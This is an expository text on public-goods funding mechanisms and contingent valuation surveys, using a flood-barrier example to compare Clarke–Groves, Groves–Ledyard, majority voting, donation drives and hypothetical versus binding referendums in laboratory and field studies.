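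They mostly did in the laboratory when the penalty was large. Chen and Plott ran four experiments with Caltech undergraduates, each with about 25 paid rounds at γ = 1 and the same number at γ = 100, in varying order. On average, the groups achieved 91.1% of the possible gains with the weak penalty and 97.7% with the strong one. They also chose the equilibrium much more often under the strong penalty and settled down faster. Chen and Tang likewise found that γ = 100 worked far better than γ = 1 in *Learning and Incentive Compatible Mechanisms for Public Goods Provision*.

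The reason seems to be that the strong penalty changes how people respond to one another. With γ = 1, most participants should cut their requests when the others ask for more, so they can overshoot if everyone adjusts at once. With γ = 100, they should move their requests towards the others' instead. If the others' total rises from 4 units to 8, the keenest participant's best request rises from about 1 to about 2. Healy reports that earlier experiments found convergence only in games of this kind, where higher requests by some make higher requests better for the rest.

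With a strong penalty, however, people's requests may hardly depend on their own preferences. With γ = 100, all five equilibrium requests in Chen and Plott's game lie within 0.02 of 1. The group could get the right amount if everyone asked for one unit, so the 97.7% may be less impressive than it looks. *Are Groves -- Ledyard Equilibria Attainable?* (1983) gives an example in which a large group may also be unable to reach an efficient equilibrium, even though one exists.

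Healy compared five mechanisms in the same laboratory game, which participants played repeatedly. Groves–Ledyard came close to its equilibrium, but a version of Clarke–Groves was the most efficient. About half the reports under it were exactly truthful, and most of the others earned participants just as much as the truth would have. These results don't help much with a flood barrier, because the street will build it only once and the council can't give residents 25 rounds of practice with real bills.

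### When the majority is wrong

A vote can reject a barrier worth building or approve one that isn't. If A valued the barrier at $200 and C at $90, the total would still be $520, but the barrier would fail by two votes to three. If A, B and C each valued it at $110, the total would be only $410, but the barrier would pass by three to two.

| Values of A to E | Median value | Average value | Vote | Street's net gain from the vote | Street's net gain under Clarke–Groves |
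|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $180, $150, $110, $60, $20 | $110 | $104 | Passes 3–2 | +$20 | −$70 |
| $200, $150, $90, $60, $20 | $90 | $104 | Fails 2–3 | $0 | −$90 |
| $110, $110, $110, $60, $20 | $110 | $82 | Passes 3–2 | −$90 | $0 |

The economist Howard Bowen worked out in 1943 when a majority vote leads to the efficient decision. If everyone pays an equal share of the cost, a majority votes yes when the median value (the middle one when values are ranked) is above that share. The good is worth its cost when the average value is above that share. If values are symmetric around their average, as in a bell curve, the median and the average are the same and the majority makes the efficient decision. The vote can also be efficient without symmetry, as on the original street, where the median and the average are both above $100. If a few people value the good very highly, the average can be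 well above the median, and majorities will reject some projects that are worth building.

The last column of the table assumes that the street loses the tax money. On that assumption, the tax can cost the street more than it gains from the right decision. Clarke–Groves gets all three decisions right, but the street does better under the vote in two of the three cases, including the one where the vote is wrong. Many economists have treated the lost money as unimportant, which makes Clarke–Groves look better than it would to the people paying the tax.

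Drexl and Kleiner count the lost money and find that voting often does better. Suppose two people's net values are equally likely to fall anywhere between −3 and 3. If everyone's values were public, the average total gain would be 1. Requiring both to vote yes gives 0.75, and Clarke–Groves gives 0.5. They also show that some voting rule does better than every other procedure that meets their conditions, as long as very strong preferences aren't too common. Uniform, bell-shaped and exponential distributions all qualify. If a few people have enormous stakes, Clarke–Groves can be better.

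The best voting rule requires just enough yes votes for the supporters' expected gains to outweigh the opponents' expected losses, and that isn't always a simple majority. If the council knows that on streets like this one supporters gain $47 on average and opponents lose $60, three votes are enough, because three supporters would gain $141 and two opponents would lose $120. If opponents typically lost $80, the rule should require four. Simple majority is best when gains and losses are symmetric around zero, which is close to Bowen's condition.

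In the laboratory experiments in *One Man, One Bid*, however, voting lost significantly more efficiency than a procedure in which people bid money for the outcome they want. The loss from voting was about as large as theory predicts. Participants' bids departed somewhat from the theory, perhaps because participants overestimated their chance of deciding the outcome, but this did little harm. The extra gains from bidding went mostly to people with moderate preferences, because the procedure redistributed the money.

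### Large groups

The money lost under Clarke–Groves tends to disappear as the group grows. With five copies of the street and a barrier costing $2,500, the net values add up to $100. No household's net value is big enough to change the decision, so nobody pays tax. Hellwig proves that in large groups this surplus is very likely to be close to zero.

Voting also works better with more voters. Ledyard and Palfrey (1990) show that if only two values are possible, a vote with the right threshold always gives the efficient decision. If every household valued the barrier at either $160 or $50, the council could work out the exact total from the number of yes votes, and should build if there were three or more. If the higher value were $200, two yes votes would be enough.

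When many values are possible, the number of yes votes no longer determines the total value exactly, but it can come close in a large group. Ledyard and Palfrey (2002), in *The Approximation of Efficient Public Good Mechanisms by Simple Voting Schemes*, prove that for every efficient mechanism there is a referendum with equal cost shares that gives a large population nearly the same total welfare.

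This is a strong result, but it depends on choosing the right threshold. In a district made up of a thousand copies of the street where A's value is $200 and C's is $90, 40% would vote yes. A majority vote would therefore reject a worthwhile barrier, however large the district. A 40% threshold would approve the barrier, but the council would need to know a good deal about people's values to choose it.

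Hellwig notes that if people's values are independent of one another and the council knows how likely each value is, a large council hardly needs to ask anyone, because it can predict the average. Prediction is harder when something unknown affects many people's values at once. A vote can still work if the unknown factor also changes the share of people who vote yes. But suppose 60% of a district supports the barrier and 40% would lose $60 each, whether or not floods are getting worse. Supporters gain $100 each if floods are getting worse and $20 if they aren't. Households then gain $36 on average if floods are getting worse and lose $12 on average if they aren't, but the vote is 60 to 40 either way. Drexl and Kleiner prove that in situations like this, Clarke–Groves beats every voting rule once the group is large enough.

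### Groups that plan their answers together

Two people can easily cheat Clarke–Groves by working together. If A and B both claim a net value of $110, neither is pivotal any longer, and together they save the whole $90. They don't need to trust each other, because neither can gain by breaking the agreement. D and E can do more damage by each claiming a loss of $200. The council then rejects the barrier, and neither owes any tax because the other's claim would have been enough to stop it.

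Bierbrauer and Hellwig (2015), in *Robustly Coalition-Proof Incentive Mechanisms for Public Good Provision are Voting Mechanisms*, show that even people who pay no tax may want to collude. In their example, ten people consider a good that costs 40, or 4 each. Seven value it at 3 and three value it at 10, for a total of 51, so the good is worth providing. Under Clarke–Groves, nobody is pivotal, so each person pays only the 4, and the seven lose 1 each. If all seven report zero, the total falls to 30, so the good is not provided and they avoid the loss.

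Bierbrauer and Hellwig prove that only voting rules can prevent this while treating everyone alike and keeping both individuals and groups truthful, whatever people believe about each other. Suppose the council doesn't build, and one household then lowers its report. This can't change the decision, and it can't change the household's own payment, because then the household would have a reason to misreport. It can't change a neighbour's payment either, because then the two could collude. So payments stay the same as each household in turn lowers its report to the lowest possible value. Once all the reports are equal, equal treatment means that every household pays the same, so they must have been paying the same at the start. A similar argument applies when the council builds, so there can be only one payment for building and one for not building.

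With payments fixed in this way, everyone who gains from the good wants the same decision. If the decision depended on how much they said they gained, they could all exaggerate, and those who lose could exaggerate their losses. The council can therefore use only the number of people who gain, which it can find by holding a vote, though the threshold for approval doesn't have to be half.

This protection rules out some good decisions. Suppose three of the ten people value the good at 10 and the rest value it at either 0 or 3. The good is worth providing when at least four people value it at 3. But at a price of 4, anyone who values it at 3 votes no, as does anyone who values it at 0, so the vote always fails three to seven. The council could get the people with values of 3 to vote yes by charging everybody 1.1 when it doesn't provide the good, but then it wastes money whenever the vote fails.

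The result also assumes that members of a group don't pay each other. With side payments, votes can be manipulated too, for example when D pays C $20 to vote no. Bierbrauer and Hellwig expect this to matter less in large populations, because a large group of would-be bribers has its own free-rider problem.

### Balancing the budget without forcing anyone to pay

Insisting on collecting exactly what the barrier costs also favors a vote, because under Drexl and Kleiner's conditions, the procedures that always balance the budget are exactly the voting rules. Those conditions let people decline to take part in the decision but still bind them to the result, so D will owe the levy even after refusing to vote.

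In *On public good provision mechanisms with dominant strategies and balanced budget*, Kuzmics and Steg (2016) require that nobody end up worse off than under the status quo, while still requiring that telling the truth be a dominant strategy and that payments match the cost. The best procedure then gives each person a fixed share of the cost and provides the good only if everybody agrees to pay. Majority rule doesn't qualify because it makes D and E pay for something they didn't want.

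If the street required unanimity, D and E would veto the barrier at $100 each. All five would accept shares set $4 below their values, but the council doesn't know those values. Unanimity is even harder to reach in large groups. Ledyard and Palfrey's 1990 study confirms earlier findings by Rob and by Mailath and Postlewaite that a large population will never get the good if participation is voluntary, unless everyone is already known to be willing to accept an equal chance of having to pay.

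## Making the levy compulsory

Voluntary payment can leave a large group without a public good it wants. It also gives people a reason to promise money they don't intend to pay, so a survey of what they would donate is a poor guide to what the good is worth to them.

### Why pledges are too high and payments too low

Suppose a residents' association asks each household whether it would give $100 if the association started a fund for the flood barrier. D values the barrier at $60, so its truthful answer is no. But a yes makes the association more likely to start the fund, and D can still give nothing once it does. So D and E should both say yes.

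A, B and C should also say yes, and truthfully, because each would give $100 rather than go without the barrier. But when the fund opens, each would rather the others paid. In the worst case, the households pledge $500 in the survey and then pay nothing into the fund, when the correct total is $300.

Hypothetical bias is economists' term for the gap between the values people state when they don't have to pay and the values they show when they do. Here the gap is $500, more than the error in either figure. Carson and Groves therefore ask why anyone would measure a donation survey's bias by comparing the survey with actual donations.

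Real fundraising drives usually raise some money. In many of them, more money buys more of the good, so even a selfish person who wants the good may find it worthwhile to give.

### What people pledge and what they pay

In a test published in 1992, researchers in Norway asked a random sample of Norwegians for the most they would pay to join the country's largest environmentalist association. They then asked the 64 people who had named at least the current membership fee to pay it, and six did. The researchers telephoned those who hadn't paid and invited them to revise their answers. They concluded that people had overstated their values in the survey, and that this explained a substantial part of the gap between what people said they would pay and what they paid, but that other reasons mattered too.

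The 58 who kept their money may have done so partly because they could expect other members to pay for the association's work. Poe, Clark and Schulze (1997), in *Can Hypothetical Questions Predict Actual Participation in Public Programs?*, quote the Norwegian researchers' admission that they "may have significant free rider problems".

Champ, Bishop and colleagues (1997) also couldn't use an incentive-compatible procedure, so in *Using donation mechanisms to value nonuse benefits from public goods* they collected voluntary donations and treated them as a lower bound on value. Someone who gives $30 presumably values the good at least that much, but people who give nothing could value it at any amount.

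That study, about removing roads in Grand Canyon National Park, was the first of three summarised in *Accounting for Respondent Uncertainty to Improve Willingness-to-Pay Estimates* (Moore, Bishop and colleagues, 2009). The other two were about wind power in Wisconsin and the reintroduction of whooping cranes. In each study, researchers asked one sample for a real donation and asked another whether they would make one. In all three, the estimated average donation was significantly higher when the donation was hypothetical.

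The three studies also asked people who said yes how certain they were, on a scale from 1 to 10, that they would really pay. Fewer than half chose 10. In *Donation Payment Mechanisms and Contingent Valuation*, Champ and Bishop (2001) use these ratings to identify the respondents responsible for the gap. Counting the less certain yes answers as no brings the survey into line with real donations, but the cutoff needed has ranged from 7 to 10. Moore and colleagues point out that the choice of cutoff is arbitrary without real payments to compare the answers with.

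Even with real payments, the adjustment fits the survey to a figure that free riding has lowered. If only A gave to the barrier fund, a researcher would have to count B's and C's answers as no to make the survey match, although both value the barrier at more than $100.

Free riding probably explains only part of these gaps. In *Which response format reveals the truth about donations to a public good?*, Brown, Champ and colleagues (1996) asked for real and hypothetical donations, either by letting people name an amount or by asking them to say yes or no to a set amount. The format mattered far more when the donation was hypothetical. Free riding lowers real payments, but it doesn't explain why two hypothetical questions give such different answers.

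### A donation with a money-back guarantee

Green electricity gave researchers a chance to test donations with less free riding. National US polls had suggested that most people would pay $6 to $25 more a month for it, but utilities' programs usually attracted fewer than 2% of customers. Free riding was one possible reason, and another was that many customers had never heard of the programs.

Poe and colleagues studied a program at Niagara Mohawk, a power company in New York State. Customers who joined would pay an extra $6 a month. If 12,000 joined, their payments would total $864,000 in the first year, enough to plant 50,000 trees and supply 1,200 homes with electricity from landfill gas. If too few joined, the company would cancel the program and refund the money. The refund removes one reason for not joining, the fear of paying for a program that never happens.

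The researchers first tried similar rules on 100 students, assigning each a value for a group investment with a $3 fee. They expected 50 to join if the students chose according to those values, and 47 did. They then telephoned households in the Buffalo area, which also ensured that everyone knew about the program. Of 142 people who received a real offer, 29 (20.4%) signed up. In a separate sample, 30.5% said they would sign up if asked. The survey overstated participation by about half, a much smaller error than in Norway.

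Poe and colleagues treat the remaining gap as a direct measure of hypothetical bias, which seems too strong. Only customers who joined would pay, so anyone who expected enough others to join could do better by staying out. A survey respondent could also encourage the program by saying yes, which cost nothing. The company cancelled the program because of financial difficulties, so the survey answers are being compared with sign-ups, not with a year of payments.

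### Which yes-or-no questions reward the truth

In their EPA workshop paper, Carson, Groves and Machina classify yes-or-no questions by the kind of good and how people pay for it. They assume respondents would want the good if it were free.

| Question about | Is truth the best answer? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A new public good with compulsory payment | Yes | The good and the bill come together |
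| A new public good with voluntary payment | No | A yes encourages the fundraiser, and the respondent can decide later whether to give |
| A new private good | No | A yes encourages the seller, and the respondent can decide later whether to buy |
| Which of two new public goods to provide | Yes | Support for one makes the other less likely |
| A change to an existing private good, or to a public facility that can charge for entry | Yes, for users | The new version replaces the old one |

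Suppose a firm asks D whether D would buy a new kind of flood gate for its front door at $100. If there is any chance D will want one, it should say yes, because having the option to buy can't hurt. D can't free ride later, since it won't get a gate without paying, but the survey will still overstate sales. If D expects the firm to sell the gates anyway and thinks its answer might affect the price, it should instead pretend to be more put off by high prices than it is.

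In *External Validity of Contingent Valuation*, researchers made the same people a hypothetical offer and a real one. Everyone who refused the hypothetical offer also refused the real one, but some who accepted the hypothetical offer didn't pay when the offer was real. If people change their minds at the same rate whatever the price, they may have said yes to keep their options open.

Carson, Groves and Machina argue that a new private good is one of the worst cases for a yes-or-no survey question. They are replying to economists who have often tested survey methods on private goods, reasoning that methods that fail for familiar purchases can't work for public goods. For a new private good, a respondent's best answer is yes across a wide range of prices, and for large and small amounts of the good alike. The same is true of donations, so people who seem to value a small project as highly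 as a large one may be responding sensibly to the question.

The choice between two public goods works differently. Suppose a charity is going to put up one of two monuments and asks residents which they prefer. Neither monument will cost them anything, and more support for one makes it more likely to be chosen, so a resident can only lose by naming the one they like less. It doesn't matter that the charity relies on donations, because the answer affects only which monument goes up.

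An example of a change to an existing good is a basic campsite with a low entrance fee that the authorities might improve while raising the fee. Campers will get one version or the other, so they should choose the one they prefer. But their answers don't show how often they would visit, because someone might prefer the improved campsite and still go less often because of the higher fee.

The question also fails for people who wouldn't use either version, since they have no reason to prefer one answer. Boxall and colleagues (1996) asked hunters in Alberta about changes to an area where few of them hunted or were likely to. The survey gave a much higher value than an estimate based on what hunters spend on travel. The two values were quite similar once the researchers adjusted the survey figure for how much the changes would affect the chance of a visit. Surveying only current users avoids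 this problem but misses people who would come if the campsite were better.

According to Carson, Groves and Machina, a question gives people an incentive to answer truthfully only if an agency can impose one of the two alternatives on them, whatever they prefer. A donor or a shopper can instead say yes now and decline to pay later.

### Surveys that come before a vote

People can have reason to answer a survey truthfully even if the real decision comes later. Suppose the council will hold a binding referendum on the $100 levy only if a survey suggests that the levy would pass. D should say no in the survey, because a yes would make the referendum more likely, and if the levy passed, D would lose $40 however it voted. D would gain nothing by saying yes now and no later, since at best it would defeat a proposal that it had helped onto the ballot.

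A should say yes both times, because it gets the barrier only if the council holds the referendum and the measure passes. Carson, Groves and Machina conclude that the only consistent answers are yes twice or no twice, unless people learn something new in between. If a donation drive follows the survey instead, saying yes in the survey gives D a chance of a free barrier with no risk of a bill.

### When some people can avoid the levy

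A levy can be compulsory in law without applying to everyone who votes on it. Suppose the council adds the levy to property tax bills and D, a tenant, doesn't receive one. The other four households must now pay $125 each. Unless D expects its landlord to raise the rent, it votes yes, because it gains $60 and pays nothing. C, which values the barrier at $110, now votes no. The barrier passes with the votes of A, B and D, and C and E pay for it unwillingly.

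Every household in this example votes for the outcome it prefers. The council would be wrong to read D's yes as evidence that the barrier is worth at least $125 to D. It can't learn anything from the vote of a tenant who pays nothing and doesn't care about flooding.

Weak enforcement has a similar effect. Suppose the council builds the barrier and then tries to collect $100 from each household, but refusing to pay costs a household only $50 on average in fines and trouble. D will vote yes, because it can have a barrier worth $60 for $50. If refusing costs only $15, E will vote yes as well. A household votes yes when it values the barrier at more than the levy or the cost of avoiding it, whichever is smaller. When avoiding the levy costs nothing, payment is voluntary and all five households vote yes.

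These problems are likely to be worse in poorer countries, where many households pay no income or property tax. Hassan, Olsen and Thorsen (2018) looked for payment methods suited to surveys in developing economies. A charge on water bills reaches only households with a water connection. A few days of compulsory work on the barrier could reach nearly everyone, but a day's time is worth more to some households than to others. People would still have a reason to vote truthfully, but to turn their votes into money values, the researcher would need to know what each household's time is worth.

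### Whether respondents expect to pay

A respondent's incentives depend on what they expect to pay, whatever the authority can legally collect. Researchers such as Zawojska, Bartczak and Czajkowski (2019) therefore separate the belief that a survey could affect policy from the belief that respondents would have to pay. Someone who doubts that they would have to pay has an extra reason to say yes. In a 2021 study, Kei Kabaya found that survey treatments aimed at the two beliefs had opposite effects on stated willingness to pay. A researcher who asks only whether people thought the survey mattered could miss doubts about payment that bias the answers.

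Attempts to make people answer more carefully can also weaken their belief that everyone will have to pay. Some surveys warn respondents that more people say yes than actually pay. Carson and Groves point out that respondents may conclude that others will avoid paying. Some will then say no, because the project seems less likely to happen or because paying for shirkers seems unfair. Others may say yes, because they hope to avoid paying too. Poe and colleagues told some respondents that eight times as many people had said yes to similar programs as had joined them, and found no difference in the answers. But their program was voluntary, so there was no compulsory bill for respondents to doubt.

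### Forcing people to pay for what they don't want

If the barrier passes at $100 each, D and E have to pay despite voting no, which leaves D $40 worse off and E $80 worse off. One objection is that nobody should have to buy something they have refused. The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell took this view of taxation in 1896 and wanted public spending to require near-unanimous consent.

The council can't answer the objection by excusing everyone who votes no. If it did, A, B and C would each do best to vote no whenever they expected the barrier to pass anyway.

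A group can sometimes fund a public good without a compulsory levy by asking for donations, with a threshold and a refund if the threshold isn't met. Traverse City's utility paid for a windmill this way after 263 customers signed up, an estimated 3.4% of those it had approached. More than a year later, 95% of them were still paying. The utility stopped taking new members once it had enough. Nobody paid unwillingly, but the scheme shows only that a small group of enthusiasts could cover the cost, and gives little idea of what the windmill was worth to everyone else.

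Defenders of compulsion can point out that A, B and C gain $140 between them, more than the $120 that D and E lose. That is a reason to build the barrier, but it doesn't help D and E unless the others compensate them. The council could reduce the losses by varying the levy according to something other than how people vote. Suppose D and E live on slightly higher ground, and the council charges them $40 each and the other three $140 each. The barrier still passes by three to two, with A, B and D in favor. C loses $30 and E loses $20, so unwilling payers lose $50 in total instead of $120. Truthful voting is still the best strategy because a person's vote doesn't affect the size of their levy.

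Another option is to require a larger majority. If the barrier needed four votes out of five, at most one household could end up paying unwillingly, and voting truthfully would still be the best strategy. But at $100 each the barrier would get fewer than four votes, and the street would lose a project worth more than it costs.

Another defence is that people consent to the voting rule, not to each result. D may lose from the barrier but gain from the next project, and could reasonably prefer majority voting to a rule that lets any neighbour block any project. This defence is convincing only if different neighbours lose from different projects. If E values the barrier at $20 because E is poor, it will probably value the next project at less than the levy too, and could end up paying for one unwanted project after another.

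## Making sure the vote counts

A compulsory levy gives people a reason to vote truthfully only if their votes can affect whether they have to pay it. On the street by the river, the council counts five votes and does what the majority wants. Researchers who use the referendum format usually cannot build anything or collect a tax, so they put the question in a survey, and respondents have to guess whether anyone will act on the answers.

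### From the ballot to the survey

The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 required the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) to write rules for assessing the damage done by oil spills. Some losses are easy to price, such as a fisherman's lost catch. But people may also value a coast they never visit, and their purchases don't show how much. Surveys were the only available way to measure this value, and the totals were large. An average of $20 per household across 100 million households comes to $2 billion. NOAA asked a panel that included the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow whether such surveys could be reliable.

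*Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation* (Arrow, Solow and colleagues, 1993) recommended treating the survey as a self-contained referendum in which respondents vote on whether to tax themselves. People sometimes vote on things like school bonds, but they hardly ever have to put a dollar figure on a public good, so the figure they name may depend on trivial details of the question. The panel also thought that asking for an amount invites exaggeration, because respondents can make a point by naming a huge sum they won't have to pay. It saw no strategic reason for respondents to answer untruthfully in a yes-or-no vote at a stated price.

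The panel also admitted that respondents know the vote is hypothetical and that no tax will follow. This undermines its argument about strategy, because someone whose answer changes nothing has no strategic reason either to lie or to tell the truth. The panel saw part of the problem, warning that people who think their vote won't matter may answer without thinking, that some may say yes to please the interviewer, and that others may say no because they think the oil industry should pay. Its main remedy was to get respondents to take the question seriously, preferably in long face-to-face interviews.

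The panel's sample question asks whether people would be willing to "contribute (or be taxed)" a given amount, as if the two were interchangeable. But a household that wants the barrier without paying for it should say yes to contributing and may well say no to being taxed.

### Consequential and inconsequential questions

Carson and Groves (2007), in *Incentive and informational properties of preference questions*, call a survey question inconsequential if the respondent doesn't think the results might influence what an agency does, or doesn't care what the agency does. Household A badly wants the flood barrier, but a question about it is inconsequential to A if a student asks it as a class exercise. The question is also inconsequential to a tenant who is about to move away and won't pay the levy, even if the council will follow the survey results exactly.

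When a question can't affect anything, every answer leaves the respondent equally well off, so economic theory doesn't even predict that people will say yes too often. Carson and colleagues add that it isn't always clear what a truthful answer to such a question would mean, so they treat votes in a binding referendum as the truth.

People can still answer a consequential question falsely. Under the street's proportional rule, the households' reports alone determined the outcome, yet every household gained by understating its value.

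When experiments find a gap between real votes and imaginary ones, critics of surveys take it as evidence that surveys exaggerate. Carson and Groves would say that the theory covers only the real vote, so we can learn little from the gap about surveys that might influence policy. Poe and Vossler agree, and complain that survey researchers have been their "own worst enemy" when they present their own surveys as purely hypothetical.

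This defence conveniently lets supporters of surveys set aside most of the unfavourable evidence. It works only if people with a small influence on the outcome vote as they would in a binding referendum.

### Imaginary votes and real ones

The best-known test is by Cummings, Elliott and colleagues (1997), in *Are Hypothetical Referenda Incentive Compatible?* They asked groups of people to vote on whether everyone in the room should give $10 to an environmental organisation in New Mexico. The money would pay for guides telling low-income households in Albuquerque whether their wells were likely to be contaminated and what they could do about it. Each person's $10 would pay for two guides. In the real version, everyone had to pay if more than half voted yes. In the hypothetical version, the experimenters described the same vote with words like "suppose" and "would", and nobody paid.

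The share voting yes was 18.2 percentage points higher when the vote was hypothetical. Cummings and colleagues concluded that hypothetical referendums aren't incentive-compatible.

However, the real vote may not have been a good benchmark. The organisation was still developing the guide, so participants could have voted no in the hope that someone else would pay for it. Taylor removed this possibility in *Incentive Compatible Referenda and the Valuation of Environmental Goods*. By then the organisation had ended the program, leaving several hundred families without a guide, but it agreed to distribute additional guides, exactly as many as each group paid for. Among students at Georgia State University, 58.4% of 77 voted yes in the hypothetical referendum and 40.5% of 79 in the real one. The gap of 17.9 points is almost the same as before, so free riding on outsiders probably didn't cause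 the original gap.

In *Are Hypothetical Referenda Incentive Compatible?*, a comment on the original study, Haab, Huang and Whitehead (1999) suggested that hypothetical votes may instead be more erratic, which can look like exaggeration. Suppose 30% of a group would vote yes if they had to pay, but half the group answers a hypothetical question by tossing a coin. The yes share rises to 40%, although nobody is exaggerating. Carson and colleagues found something similar in their data, where making the vote hypothetical had a statistically clearer effect on the spread of the estimated values than on the share voting yes.

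Carelessness can't be the whole explanation, because voting at random wouldn't turn a minority into a majority except by chance. Taylor's 58.4% is close enough to half to be a fluke, but Poe and Vossler report a larger gap from an experiment by Landry and List (2007). Visitors to a sports card show voted on whether everyone in the room should buy an old football ticket. At a price of $5, 33% voted yes when the vote was real and 84% when it was hypothetical. At $10, the shares were 19% and 75%, so people in the hypothetical votes were leaning towards yes.

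### Whether a small chance is enough

Cummings and Taylor (1998) varied the chance that a vote on the Albuquerque guides would be binding. The share voting yes fell as that chance rose.

In theory, the yes share can be anything when the vote has no chance of counting, but it should be the same at every chance above zero. A gradual decline in the yes share is therefore a puzzle, and it suggests that people respond to how likely their vote is to count, not only to whether it could.

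Carson and colleagues ran their own test at a sports card show in Tucson in 2001. The good was a ticket stub from the 1996 baseball game in which Cal Ripken Jr. set the world record for most games played in a row. If more than half the room voted yes, everyone paid $10 and got a stub. In some groups, the experimenters rolled a ten-sided die after a successful vote to decide whether it would count. If it didn't, nobody paid or got a stub.

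| Share voting yes (number of voters) | Certain to bind | 80% chance | 50% chance | 20% chance | Hypothetical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carson and colleagues, $10 | 45.8% (96) | 41.3% (46) | 48.1% (52) | 44.0% (50) | 60.3% (58) |
| Landry and List, $5 | 33% (64) | – | 32% (59) | – | 84% (64) |
| Landry and List, $10 | 19% (64) | – | 20% (59) | – | 75% (64) |

In each row, the yes share is roughly constant as long as the vote might count, and jumps when it can't. Carson and colleagues suspect that Cummings and Taylor found a slope instead because their voters thought the guides might get funded in some other way.

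The groups were small, though, so the results are compatible with a true difference of 15 points in either direction between the 50 people whose vote had a 20% chance of binding and the 96 whose vote was certain to bind. Landry and List's figures make it less likely that votes change much with the chance of binding, but they tested only one chance between zero and certainty.

Neither experiment tested a positive chance of binding below 20%, and the theory could easily fail there. The proof assumes that voters care only about outcomes. Suppose D also gets $1 worth of satisfaction from saying yes to a good cause, and thinks there is a 30% chance that its neighbours will split two and two. If the result is certain to bind, a false yes costs D $12 on average, so D votes no. But if the chance of binding is below about 8%, the false yes costs less than $1 on average, and D votes yes. E, with more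 to lose, switches at about 4%. On a street of such people, the yes share would stay flat as the chance of binding fell from 100% to about 8%, and then start to rise.

This might also help explain why the experiments disagree. Helping poor families find out whether their water is safe is probably more satisfying than voting for a ticket stub. If saying yes were worth $5 to D and E, they would switch at about 42% and 21%, and an experimenter would see a slope. In a survey of thousands of people, the chance that any one answer decides the outcome is far below all these figures.

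### Votes that are only advice

Telling people the exact odds that their votes will count is also unlike a real survey, which usually says only that officials will see the results. Vossler and Evans (2009), in *Bridging the Gap between the Field and the Lab*, came closer to this. Students voted on whether everyone in their session should pay for a recycling container in a campus classroom, at a cost of $1, $3, $6 or $8 each. Some votes were binding and some were hypothetical. In others, the experimenters said they would treat the votes as advice, and that more yes votes would make them more likely to go ahead, but didn't say how they would decide. (In fact they simply followed the majority, so the instructions weren't quite true.)

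The estimated value of the container was about twice as high in the hypothetical votes as in the binding ones, while the advisory and binding votes gave statistically similar values. A simpler comparison of the raw votes shows the same pattern but is only marginally significant. Vossler and Evans also tested advisory votes that participants regarded as inconsequential, and found that those were biased too. For an advisory vote to avoid this bias, people therefore have to believe that someone might act on the result.

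### When influence is a belief

An experimenter can set the chance that a vote counts, but a survey researcher can only ask respondents what they think it is. Herriges and colleagues (2010) did this in a survey about paying to improve water quality at a lake in Iowa. Respondents rated the survey's likely effect on policy from 1 (no effect) to 5 (a definite effect). According to Poe and Vossler, fewer than 7% chose 1. Their answers implied a different spread of values from everyone else's, while people who chose 2 or more answered similarly. The theory predicts this difference between people who expect no influence and people who expect some. The result may not be typical, because similar surveys had already affected policy in Iowa.

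Results from Quebec fit the theory less well. Vossler and colleagues proved that any positive chance of influencing policy is enough to get truthful answers, but they concluded from their field experiment that surveys can get them if respondents see "more than a weak chance" of influence.

A later Quebec survey shows how much can depend on this belief. It compared willingness to pay for a good with willingness to accept, the smallest payment a person would take to go without it. For environmental goods, willingness to accept is typically about six times willingness to pay, and critics have taken gaps of that size as evidence that survey answers don't reflect real preferences. In *Revisiting the Gap Between the Willingness-to-Pay and Willingness-to-Accept*, Vossler, Bergeron and colleagues (2020) asked 1,048 people about protecting wetlands in the north of the province. About half voted on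 a yearly tax increase to raise the protected share from 14% to either 35% or 50%. The others voted on giving up that increase in protection in return for a yearly tax credit.

After voting, respondents said how likely they thought the government was to take their vote and other people's into account. About 24% thought it very unlikely. The researchers classed another 52% as having a weak belief in their influence and the remaining 23% as having at least a moderate one.

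| Belief in influence | Willingness to pay per year (Canadian dollars) | Willingness to accept per year (Canadian dollars) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring beliefs | $316 | $55,743, with a standard error of about $600,000 | No usable estimate |
| None | No usable estimate | No usable estimate | No usable estimate |
| Weak | $248 to $308 | No usable estimate | No usable estimate |
| At least moderate | $836 to $887 | $951 to $1,033 | 1.1 to 1.2 |

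The ranges come from three versions of the statistical model. For the whole sample, the estimate of willingness to accept is meaningless because people were about as likely to take a small tax credit as a large one. Only people who believed at least moderately in their own influence responded sensibly to the amount, and among them the usual gap between willingness to accept and willingness to pay nearly disappears.

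That group is only about 240 people, split between the two questions, and the data are compatible with a true ratio of nearly 2, though that is still far below 6. The researchers don't claim that a ratio near 1 must be correct, since theory allows large gaps for goods that have no close substitute. They think a small gap is plausible here because people mainly wanted the wetlands for clean water, which they can also get from filters and bottles.

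The figures for willingness to pay are harder to reconcile with the theory. People with a moderate belief in their influence were apparently willing to pay about three times as much as people with a weak one. If any chance of influence is enough to make people vote truthfully, both groups did so, and the gap must come from other differences between the people in them.

### Why believers and non-believers are hard to compare

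An experimenter can roll a die to decide whose vote counts, but people taking a survey form their own beliefs about whether it matters, and those who believe it does may differ in other ways from those who don't. People who trust the government are more likely to think it will listen and also more likely to give it money for wetlands. People who care a lot about wetlands may want to believe that the survey matters. Comparing believers with non-believers therefore mixes the effect of the belief with the effects of trust and concern for wetlands.

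Voting may also affect the beliefs people report. In two studies that varied the order of the questions, people reported weaker beliefs when asked after the vote than when asked before it. In the wetlands survey, the belief question came after the vote.

This could have helped to close the gap between willingness to pay and willingness to accept in Quebec. Suppose people who have just voted yes, whether to the tax or to the tax credit, are more likely to say that the government will listen. Keeping only the people who say this would then raise the share of yes votes in both halves of the sample. More yes votes to the tax raise estimated willingness to pay, and more yes votes to the tax credit lower estimated willingness to accept. The estimates would move closer together even if belief had no effect on anyone's honesty.

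The wetlands study tried to account for differences between the groups by adjusting for characteristics such as age-related status, education and charitable giving. It also used each person's response date, because people who answered later, as a provincial election approached, had less faith in their influence, presumably for reasons unrelated to how much they valued wetlands. The researchers found no sign that hidden traits were driving both beliefs and votes, but their test for willingness to pay was too imprecise to detect much. They estimated the correlation between the hidden influences at −0.05 with a standard error of 0.81, on a scale that runs only from −1 to 1.

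A cleaner approach is to change people's beliefs at random. In *Addressing empirical challenges related to the incentive compatibility of stated preferences methods* (2017), Czajkowski, Vossler and colleagues gave respondents versions of a survey that put more or less emphasis on its possible role in policy. Beliefs about the survey's influence were significantly related to what people said they would pay, but the wording had a much smaller effect. Perhaps a few sentences can't do much to change how people see their government. Beliefs may also matter less than the comparisons between believers and non-believers suggest.

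### Asking people what they believe

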